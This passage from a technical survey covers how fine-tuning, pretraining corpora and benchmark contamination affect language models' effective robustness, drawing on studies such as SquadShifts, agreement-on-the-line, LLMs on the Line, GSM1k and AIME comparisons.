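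Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness rose and fell in much the same way whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Training only the last layer leaves the pretrained features intact, so the loss can't come entirely from overwriting them. A new last layer can learn to use those features in a way that suits only the training set. That would explain why parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which also leaves most of the weights unchanged, didn't make question-answering models more robust.

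The analogy with image models fails in at least one place. Image models with a new output layer were still well above the trend partway through training, but question-answering models with a new span-prediction layer stayed close to it after a few hundred examples. Learning to mark the start and end of an answer may be a bigger departure from pretraining than learning to name an object, or the averages over 15 test sets may hide a small peak. Awadalla and colleagues also stopped at 1,024 examples, about 1 percent of SQuAD, so their experiment doesn't follow the GPT models to full fine-tuning.

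### Training on six datasets instead of one

Adding SQuAD examples increases the amount of fine-tuning data but not its variety. Miller and colleagues examined more varied data by testing models from the MRQA 2019 shared task, a competition whose entrants trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. They ran these models on the SquadShifts test sets and compared them with the line for SQuAD models.

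The best of them, Delphi, was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. The table compares it with models that have almost the same SQuAD score.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Reddit F1 | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (six datasets) | 94.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| XLNET-123++ (also trained on SQuAD's development set) | 94.9 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
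| Human average | 95.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

Delphi scored 2.6 points higher than SpanBERT on Reddit and 2.9 points higher on Amazon. Because the SQuAD scores are so close, these gaps roughly equal the difference in effective robustness. Delphi's lead over XLNET-123++ on Amazon was only 0.5 points, within the margin of error, so the Reddit evidence is stronger.

Delphi's distance from the line depends on the scale, as it did for BERT and XLNet. The slopes and average drops that Miller and colleagues report put Delphi roughly 5 points above the straight line on Reddit and 7 on Amazon. A similar estimate on the probit scale gives 3 to 4 points on both datasets. Delphi is therefore one of the few fine-tuned models in the question-answering evidence that stay above the trend on both scales.

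Delphi's SQuAD score was among the highest of any model, and it scored higher than every other model on both Reddit and Amazon, though still about 4 points below people on each. So its effective robustness, unlike that of the prompted models, isn't due to a low SQuAD score.

However, many of the other MRQA models showed little or no improvement over the SQuAD line despite training on the same six datasets, so variety alone can't be enough. Miller and colleagues note that the gains were clearest among models with high SQuAD scores. Perhaps a stronger pretrained network benefits more from varied examples. But the straight line also tends to underestimate performance at the top of the scale, which would make the strongest models look robust regardless of their training data.

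Even for Delphi, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because six datasets contain more examples than one and Delphi may also differ from SpanBERT and XLNET-123 in its training method. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on equal numbers of examples, taken either from SQuAD alone or from all six datasets. If only the model fine-tuned on all six showed effective robustness, variety would have to be the cause.

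### Which examples make the difference

Variety may matter because it brings in examples that contradict a shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced pretrained models' gains on tests of shortcuts to the few such examples in the training data. For the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests, one of these examples would be a pair of sentences that share words, but where the first does not entail the second.

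The effect of adding data would then depend on what the new data contain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one example in 500 contradicts the word-overlap shortcut. A sample of 1,500 examples would contain about three of these, and a model might well learn only the shortcut. A training set of 400,000 would contain about 800, perhaps enough for a pretrained model to learn the exception. More data of the same kind could then lower the score on a shortcut test at first and raise it later. Utama and colleagues' results, where 512 examples per label lowered accuracy on HANS, would be part of the initial drop.

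Andreassen and colleagues directly tested how the choice of fine-tuning examples affects effective robustness, though only on images. They fine-tuned models on the 5,000 easiest images in the CIFAR-10 training set, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 chosen at random. Effective robustness was highest with the hard images and lowest with the easy ones. The hard images also helped networks with no pretraining, so preserving what pretraining provides can't be their only benefit.

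They offer two possible reasons. The new CIFAR-10 test set may contain more difficult images than the original, so hard training images resemble it more closely, or hard images may be more varied. If the first reason is correct, the result would apply only to test sets that are harder in the same way, but the experiment doesn't show which one is. Training on only the hard images also gave lower ID accuracy than training on random ones, so it would be a poor way to build a model for ordinary use.

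### Attempts to keep the robustness

Stopping fine-tuning early is the simplest way to keep effective robustness, but it leaves the model less accurate on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Andreassen and colleagues looked for a way to finish fine-tuning without losing effective robustness.

The researchers first suspected that the models were forgetting what they had learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 percent to 39 percent by the time it reached 92 percent on CIFAR-10. When the researchers used a replay buffer, which mixes ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Its effective robustness was no better, so remembering the pretraining task is evidently not enough to stay robust on a new one.

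They then removed the need for a new output layer by training the network to label CIFAR-10 pictures with ImageNet's categories. This made no significant difference at the end of training, with or without the replay buffer. Prompt fine-tuning also reuses the existing output layer, and its advantage in question answering shrinks as the number of examples grows, so reusing the layer may delay the loss of effective robustness without preventing it. Changing the difficulty of the examples during training didn't prevent the loss either.

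Adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning can lower effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues compared two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. One was also trained on the smaller standard ImageNet in between, and its peak effective robustness was about 1 point lower. The equivalent for a language model would be training on one narrow dataset before the task itself, but this result alone can't show that language models behave the same way.

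All of these attempts change how the model trains. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed combining the original and the fine-tuned model after training has finished, by interpolating between their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ stands for the weights after it, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it, then α = 0.5 gives 0.4. Applying the same calculation to every weight produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either original.

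The combined model's accuracy need not be halfway between those of the other two models, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The method is worth using if some value of α keeps most of the ID accuracy gained in fine-tuning and gives a higher OOD score than the fine-tuned model. That would be an absolute improvement on unfamiliar data, not only an improvement relative to the baseline.

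Whether it makes sense to interpolate between a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning depends on how the model is fine-tuned. A GPT model that generates its answers has the same layers before and after fine-tuning, so every weight has a counterpart. A span-prediction layer starts with random weights, and mixing those back in would not restore anything the model learned in pretraining. RXF and FreeLB, the robustness methods in the 350-model survey, both change the training process, so their failure there is not evidence against interpolation.

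## Whether the choice of pretraining text moves the line

Interpolating between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can only restore robustness that the pretrained model already had. In image models, that robustness depends on the pretraining data. CLIP and networks pretrained on other image collections follow different ID-OOD lines, even when researchers train the same kind of output layer on each. Two studies tested whether the pretraining corpus has a similar effect in language models, and their results seem to conflict. One found that fine-tuned models follow a single line even if they were pretrained on different corpora. The other found that, without fine-tuning, models follow a separate curve for each corpus.

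### One line for eleven pretrained models

In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned eleven pretrained models on SQuAD and tested them on SquadShifts. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of OPT, a small GPT-Neo, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of Llama that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. They added a new span-prediction layer to each model, then trained all the weights of the GPT and OPT models and used LoRA for the three Llama models.

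On each SquadShifts test set, the fine-tuned models fell on one line whatever their pretraining corpus. The same happened in textual entailment with models trained on MultiNLI and tested out of distribution on SNLI and on MultiNLI genres absent from the training data. In the 350-model survey, three types of transformer pretrained on different corpora also shared one trend.

Saxena and colleagues point out that this goes against the common view that pretraining data influence effective robustness. They suspect that the corpora used to pretrain these language models are much more alike than the image collections used to train vision models, but they didn't test this.

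The published contents of the corpora only partly support the idea. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-2's corpus as entirely web pages. GPT-Neo's corpus, The Pile, is 38 percent web pages, 28 percent academic text, 15 percent books and 13 percent code. OPT's corpus adds social media to The Pile, and the first Llama's corpus was 82 percent web pages. All of them contain a lot of web text, but GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were trained on quite different mixtures.

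The eleven models also come from four families, so they represent only about four corpora. Only GPT-Neo was pretrained on The Pile alone, and a small deviation by a single model would be easy to miss.

### Estimating the line without OOD labels

The study mainly aimed to predict OOD scores without labelled OOD data. It used agreement-on-the-line, a method Baek, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method relies on how often two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. For question answering, agreement is the F1 score of one model's answer with the other model's answer as the reference. If one model answers "three newspapers" to the Notre Dame question and the other answers "three", their agreement is 67 out of 100.

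Baek and colleagues found that when ID and OOD accuracy follow a line, ID and OOD agreement follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of model i) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of model i) + b

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement of models i and j) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement of models i and j) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a is the slope and b is the intercept. The second equation needs no OOD labels, so researchers can use it to fit a and b, then substitute them into the first.

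Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80 percent of ID questions and 70 percent of OOD questions, and another pair agrees on 90 and 82 percent. The line through these two points on the probit scale has a slope of about 0.89 and an intercept of about −0.22. This line predicts an OOD accuracy of about 76 percent for a model with 85 percent ID accuracy.

This simple version of the method is called ALine-S. Because it places every model exactly on the line, it assumes that each one has an effective robustness of zero, and so it can't identify an unusually robust model. A second version, ALine-D, writes one equation for each pair of models:

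½ [Φ⁻¹(OODᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(OODⱼ)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreementᵢⱼ) + a · {½ [Φ⁻¹(IDᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(IDⱼ)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreementᵢⱼ)}

The only unknowns are the OOD accuracies on the left. Ten models give 45 equations, one for each pair, and least squares finds the ten accuracies that fit them best. Because each equation uses that pair's OOD agreement, ALine-D can place a model above or below the line.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, for a mixture of GPT, OPT and Llama models with different starting weights in the output layer. The last column shows the error of the most accurate of four other methods, most of which rely on how confident a model is in its answers.

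| OOD test set | ALine-D error (%) | ALine-S error (%) | Best other method, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-Wiki | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| New York Times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Reddit | 3.6 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Amazon | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| SNLI | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The advantage of using agreement is clearest on Reddit and Amazon, where scores drop most. The comparison is uneven for question answering because the confidence-based methods had to predict exact matches instead of F1.

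These errors also indicate how close the models fall to a single line. ALine-S uses one line for all the corpora, and its average error on Reddit is 3.5 percent, or about 2 points for a model that scores 60. The corpora in this study therefore can't have shifted the Reddit line by much, though a difference of one or two points between them could still go unnoticed.

### Why the output layers need different starting weights

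Agreement-on-the-line only works if models make different mistakes. OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, so agreement must fall by a corresponding amount for the method to work. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may instead share biases that lead them to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text, which keeps their agreement high. The agreement line then lies too close to the diagonal, where ID and OOD scores are equal, and the method predicts OOD accuracy that is too high.

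Saxena and colleagues compared three ways of making copies of one model differ: giving each copy a new output layer with different random starting weights, showing each copy the training data in a different order, and training each copy on a different random tenth of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error for models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

| Model | Test set | Random output layers (%) | Data order (%) | Data subsets (%) |
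|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Amazon | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Reddit | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-125M | Amazon | 6.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | Reddit | 5.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| BERT | Amazon | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| BERT | Reddit | 8.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |

Random output layers gave the lowest error in every row, though for BERT they were only slightly better than changing the data order. In textual entailment, however, when the researchers froze GPT-2 Medium and trained only the output layer, data subsets gave a slightly lower error on SNLI (5.3 percent) than random output layers (5.9 percent).

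When GPT-2 generated its answers as text, it had no new output layer to vary, so Saxena and colleagues randomised the starting weights of LoRA instead. In this setting, all three methods produced enough disagreement for the agreement and accuracy lines to match. The researchers suggest that models choosing among all possible tokens can differ in more ways than models marking a span in a passage.

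### A separate curve for each corpus

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. None had been fine-tuned on a task. The researchers pretrained models of up to 420 million parameters on one of three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (filtered general web pages), or The Pile without its copyrighted text. These were either Llama models, which are transformers, or Mamba models, which carry information forward in a compressed running state instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. The researchers also included public models of up to 20 billion parameters.

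The researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is low when a model assigns a high probability to the text that comes next. For nine multiple-choice tests, including exam questions from MMLU and everyday situations from HellaSwag, they gave the model each question and measured its loss on the correct answer only.

A shifted power law describes how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another:

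L_y(f) ≈ K · (L_x(f) − E_x|p)^κ + E_y|p

- f is a model with a given number of parameters, pretrained on a given number of tokens from corpus p.
- L_x(f) and L_y(f) are its losses on datasets x and y, which are on the horizontal and vertical axes.
- E_x|p and E_y|p are the lowest losses on x and y that a model trained on corpus p could reach with unlimited size and data.
- K and κ are fitted numbers that set the height and the bend of the curve.

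Suppose E_x|p is 2.5, E_y|p is 3, K is 1.2 and κ is 0.8, all invented values. A model with a loss of 3.5 on x would have a loss of 4.2 on y. If further training lowered its loss on x to 2.9, its loss on y would fall to about 3.6. Subtracting the minimum loss from each loss and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ, much as the logit straightens the relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

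For each configuration, Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected 200 to 800 checkpoints. They first estimated the two minimum losses from how loss falls as models and training data grow, then fitted K and κ. To test a factor such as architecture, they pretrained new models from scratch with that factor changed and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They measured the effect as the area between the old and new curves over a range of 2 bits per byte, a unit that makes losses comparable across tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens).

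| Factor changed | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Length of text the model can process | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Averaged over the range, the gap is 0.11 bits per byte when the corpus changes and about 0.01 for the other factors. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

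The null result for optimizers covers learning rates, schedules and weight decay, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out models trained with the Adam optimizer, most of which failed to converge. Some public models also lay off the curve for their corpus, possibly because they use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, but the researchers didn't investigate this.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models trained on the same corpus have matching capabilities when their loss is equal. They call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and rely on it to draw conclusions from models with as few as 4 million parameters. Because they keep the corpus fixed, their experiments don't test how a different corpus would change the curve, and they expect research on data to need other methods.

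### Which text to put on the horizontal axis

Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis for every model, even those pretrained on C4 or The Pile. Models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu have an advantage on that axis that they may not have on the tests, and this alone could shift their curves. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the plots with C4 loss. The pretraining corpus still had a substantial effect, and the tokenizer and architecture still had little.

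C4 is one of the three pretraining corpora, so this check instead favors the models pretrained on it. RefinedWeb, another collection of web pages, is a fairer test because none of the three groups of models was trained on it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues publish RefinedWeb losses for six models of about 420 million parameters, each pretrained on roughly 8 billion tokens.

| Corpus | Architecture | RefinedWeb | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Average of the five tests |
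|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.77 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 5.06 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.74 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.76 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 5.58 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.77 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.85 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.69 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.82 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

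The models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu and The Pile have almost the same loss on RefinedWeb, but the FineWeb-Edu models have a much lower average loss on the tests. The choice of axis therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's educational pages probably help, since more than half of the difference comes from MMLU, which contains exam questions, as do the two ARC tests.

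C4 and The Pile have similar averages but differ on individual tests. Models pretrained on C4 have lower losses on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense, while models pretrained on The Pile have lower losses on MMLU and both ARC tests. A corpus can therefore put a model on a better curve for one test and a worse curve for another. *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) reports lower loss when the training text more closely resembles the evaluation text, which may explain these differences.

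Architecture matters more on some individual tests than it does on average. On ARC-Easy, the two FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46, which is about as large as some of the differences between corpora.

### Do the two results conflict?

Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies measure different things. Saxena and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an openly published language model, with zero-shot prompting. They found a weak correlation between ID and OOD F1, even though all the checkpoints came from one model. In 2024, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found regular loss-to-loss curves for models of the same design. Loss can therefore follow a smooth curve even when zero-shot F1 doesn't, perhaps because F1 also depends on whether the model gives its answer in the expected form.

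A lower loss on the correct answer doesn't guarantee more correct answers, because the model may also assign a higher probability to the wrong options. One set of Mamba models followed the power law closely on ARC-Challenge but never scored above chance. The gaps between corpora may therefore be larger or smaller in accuracy than in loss.

The other main difference is fine-tuning, which might erase differences between corpora. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect among 16-million-parameter models that differ in how their pretraining was spread across separate holders of data. The models had clearly different losses after pretraining, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and ranked in a different order. Training only the output layer preserved more of the original order. However, the models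 are very small and differ in training method, not corpus.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how the same models ranked on two benchmarks of mathematical problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed when the researchers tested the models directly, but became much more consistent once each model had practised the task. If some corpora prepare models better for a particular kind of question, practice would reduce that advantage and could move models from different corpora towards one line.

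Some effects of the pretraining text remain after fine-tuning, however. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on The Pile, leaving out one type of text each time and keeping the number of training steps the same. They then fine-tuned each model on NaturalQuestions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table shows changes in score relative to a model pretrained on the whole corpus.

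| Text removed (share of The Pile) | Wikipedia datasets | Biomedical datasets | Academic datasets | Common-sense datasets | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages (27%) | −3.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 | −8.0 | −4.8 |
| Books (7%) | −3.5 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| PubMed medical articles (15%) | −0.3 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers (13%) | −0.3 | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
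| Wikipedia (2%) | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −4.4 | −0.3 |

Removing Common Crawl lowered scores everywhere, which could mean the model moved down the same line. Removing PubMed looks more like a loss of effective robustness, because scores barely changed on the Wikipedia datasets, which include NaturalQuestions, but fell by 5.8 on the biomedical ones.

These figures call for caution because Longpre and colleagues pretrained each model only once. Removing PubMed also lowered common-sense scores by 5.9, for no obvious reason. Every model with text removed did worse on common sense, so the full model may have scored high there by chance. The biomedical result is more convincing because it is the largest drop in its column and is where one would expect it. But Longpre and colleagues didn't fit an ID-OOD line, so they can't show directly whether any corpus moved it.

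Their experiment with dates also suggests that the corpus has a lasting effect. They pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned them on news, Twitter and scientific tasks with training data from particular years. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each year between the pretraining text and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on data from the same period as the test data. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning data and the test data lowered scores by 2.8 points. For a 20-million-parameter model, the average drop from the pretraining mismatch was only 0.08 points, so experiments with very small models may miss such effects.

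*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 one-billion-parameter models that differ in pretraining data, objective or other settings. Perplexity was misleading for predicting which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. Other measurements taken from the pretrained models cut the error rate of these predictions by more than half, so fine-tuning did not erase all systematic differences between the models. These results fit the finding that equal loss predicts equal performance only when the corpus is the same, but the differences could also come from the study's other changes to pretraining.

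The two results can both be correct if fine-tuning removes differences in how well models know the task, but not in how well they know the subject. News articles, Reddit posts and product reviews resemble text that is common on the web, and every model in the SquadShifts comparison had seen a lot of web text. The corpora would then only need to cover these sources well enough, and would not need to be alike overall, as Saxena and colleagues suspect they are. On medical questions, where coverage varies more, the corpus could still move the line. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since they found that the amount of pretraining text made little difference in question answering except on BioASQ.

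A direct test would fine-tune the FineWeb-Edu, C4 and Pile models on SQuAD and measure loss and F1 on SquadShifts and BioASQ before and after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Until then, a baseline that combines fine-tuned models from several corpora seems reasonable for SquadShifts, but less safe for specialised text. Prompted models have no fine-tuning to reduce these differences, so the corpus could still be a reason for their distance from the baseline.

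## How recent large language models score on known benchmarks and newly written equivalents

A large language model used only through prompting has no single task-specific training set. Its developer trained it on web text, books, code and many kinds of tasks, often without publishing the list, so no test set is clearly in-distribution. Researchers instead treat a well-known public benchmark as the in-distribution test and a newly written or altered version of it as the out-of-distribution test.

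### What a point below the line means in this design

Miller and colleagues found little sign that the leaderboard models' SQuAD scores were too high. Scores on a public benchmark are less reliable, because its questions and answers may have been on the web for years. If a model saw them in training (contamination), its ID score rises and its point moves to the right, below the line, even though the model is no worse at new questions.

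Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share c. Its score on the public benchmark is

ID = c + (1 − c) · p

If a model answers 70 percent of unseen questions correctly and has memorized the answers to 30 percent of the public test, it scores 79 percent on the public test and 70 percent on an equally hard new one. Uncontaminated models would score the same on both, so this model's score on the new test is 9 points lower than their trend predicts from its public score.

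Contamination can also distort the baseline. If all the baseline models had memorised 30 percent of the answers to the in-distribution test, their line would predict an OOD score of (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 57 percent, for a clean model that scores 70 percent on both tests. The clean model would then seem to have 13 points of effective robustness, only because its developer kept the test out of the training data.

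### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a mathematics test

GSM8K is OpenAI's 2021 set of grade-school math word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new version called GSM1k, inspired by the rebuilt ImageNet test. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote new problems with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded problems whose answers differed. They also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems.

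People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set is probably no harder.

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with five solved GSM8K examples in the prompt, then repeated the test with examples from elsewhere.

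| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (a version of Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
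| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The correlation between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is above 0.99. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time scored almost as well on both. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K in training. Mistral Large's small drop supports this, since Mistral is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model.

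However, a line on the logit scale would predict much of the strong models' advantage. The 16 models that scored between 40 and 70 on GSM8K lost 4.3 points on average. A line that allows for this loss predicts a drop of about 1.7 points at a score of 90. The 11 models that scored above 85 lost 0.9 points on average, so as a group they were less than a point above the line. The drops of individual models are also unreliable, as the last column shows.

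To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy on the newly written problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Math-Shepherd was an exception, with a large drop but a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned a high probability and had almost no drop, although their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers train on problems similar to GSM8K's or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. Either practice could raise GSM8K scores even if no test questions were in the training data.

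### Practising the type of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the wider practice of using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, which they don't consider cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version that selects web pages for pretraining by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the best matches are only moderately similar, so this method can prepare a model for a test without training it on the test itself.

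Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models that had been through pretraining only, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They separated the models trained before November 2023 from the later ones, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. Their regression was

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θ · N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c_e is the point at which models start to beat chance, r is chance accuracy, and α is the slope. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

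The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. When the researchers fine-tuned only copies of older models, the copies gained a lead much like that of the newer models.

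Memorisation of the questions doesn't explain the pattern well. The newer models had no apparent lead on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual format, but a lead appeared when researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU.

This regression shows what a newly written copy of a benchmark can miss, although θ isn't effective robustness because the horizontal axis is computation. Practice at word problems raises scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k, which moves a model along the line. It would move a model off the line only if the second test used a different format, and the model would then look fragile when it was only well practised on the first test. Giving every model the same practice removes that difference. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports a similar effect from a single example followed by reinforcement learning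 on the benchmark's other questions, which would help where no large practice set exists. However, the adjusted scores describe models after extra training, and most people use models without it.

### Replications that fit a trend

Few replications from 2025 and 2026 relate the two scores by a fitted line. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is the closest to the original definition. Its ID test is MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, and its OOD test is the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 new questions a year. The regression is

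logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · post + ε

where post is 1 for models released after the competition took place on 6 February 2025, and ε is random error. All the models are newer than MATH-500, so any of them may have seen it, but only the later ones could have trained on the AIME questions. A positive γ would mean that the later models lie above the earlier models' line, either because the questions leaked or because they generalise better.

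The study compared 90 models over the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered, which avoids extrapolation. The estimate of γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). Newer models that scored higher on both tests had therefore mostly moved further along the line, though the data can't rule out a modest shift.

*MathArena* (2025) compares models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using a reference line based on human contestants instead of other models. The line pairs the scores that fall at the same human percentile in each year. If contestants at a given percentile scored 60 percent one year and 50 percent the next, a model that scored 60 percent on the first test would be expected to score 50 percent on the second. Many models scored 10 to 20 percent higher on the 2024 questions than the line predicts from their 2025 scores, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 percent higher.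 The plot has the older test on the vertical axis, so a model above the line here would be below it in the usual layout.

The human line corrects for a year with harder questions only if the same questions are hard for people and models. Some newly written questions also resemble ones already online, as the MathArena researchers found for eight of the AIME 2025 problems.

### Replications that report only gaps

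*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) shows why drops in AIME scores need such a correction. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B scored 40 percent on questions from 1983 to 2024 and 1 percent on those from 2025. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost between 7 and 30 percent, with OpenAI's o1 losing the least. But the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) finds that most models also did much worse on the 1994 questions, which had been public for decades, so some years are harder for models. With 30 questions, a score of 50 percent also has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 points either way. A harder year or sampling error could explain a drop of 7, but neither could easily explain a fall from 40 to 1.

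Scores drop similarly on coding benchmarks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has one public set of programming tasks and one drawn from companies' private code. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 percent of the public tasks and 17.8 percent of the private ones, and GPT-5 solved 23.1 and 14.9 percent. The public scores are almost equal, so Claude's 3-point lead on private code would count as effective robustness if it exceeded sampling error. Private code may also differ from public code in ways unrelated to leaks.

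The most recent models in these comparisons are DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. They were tested on DeepSWE, a public benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 113 programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination, and on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of those tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's score fell from 75.8 percent on the public version to 62.5 percent on the altered one, and Kimi's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Kimi scored higher on both versions and lost slightly more, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the altered tasks are harder, not just less familiar.

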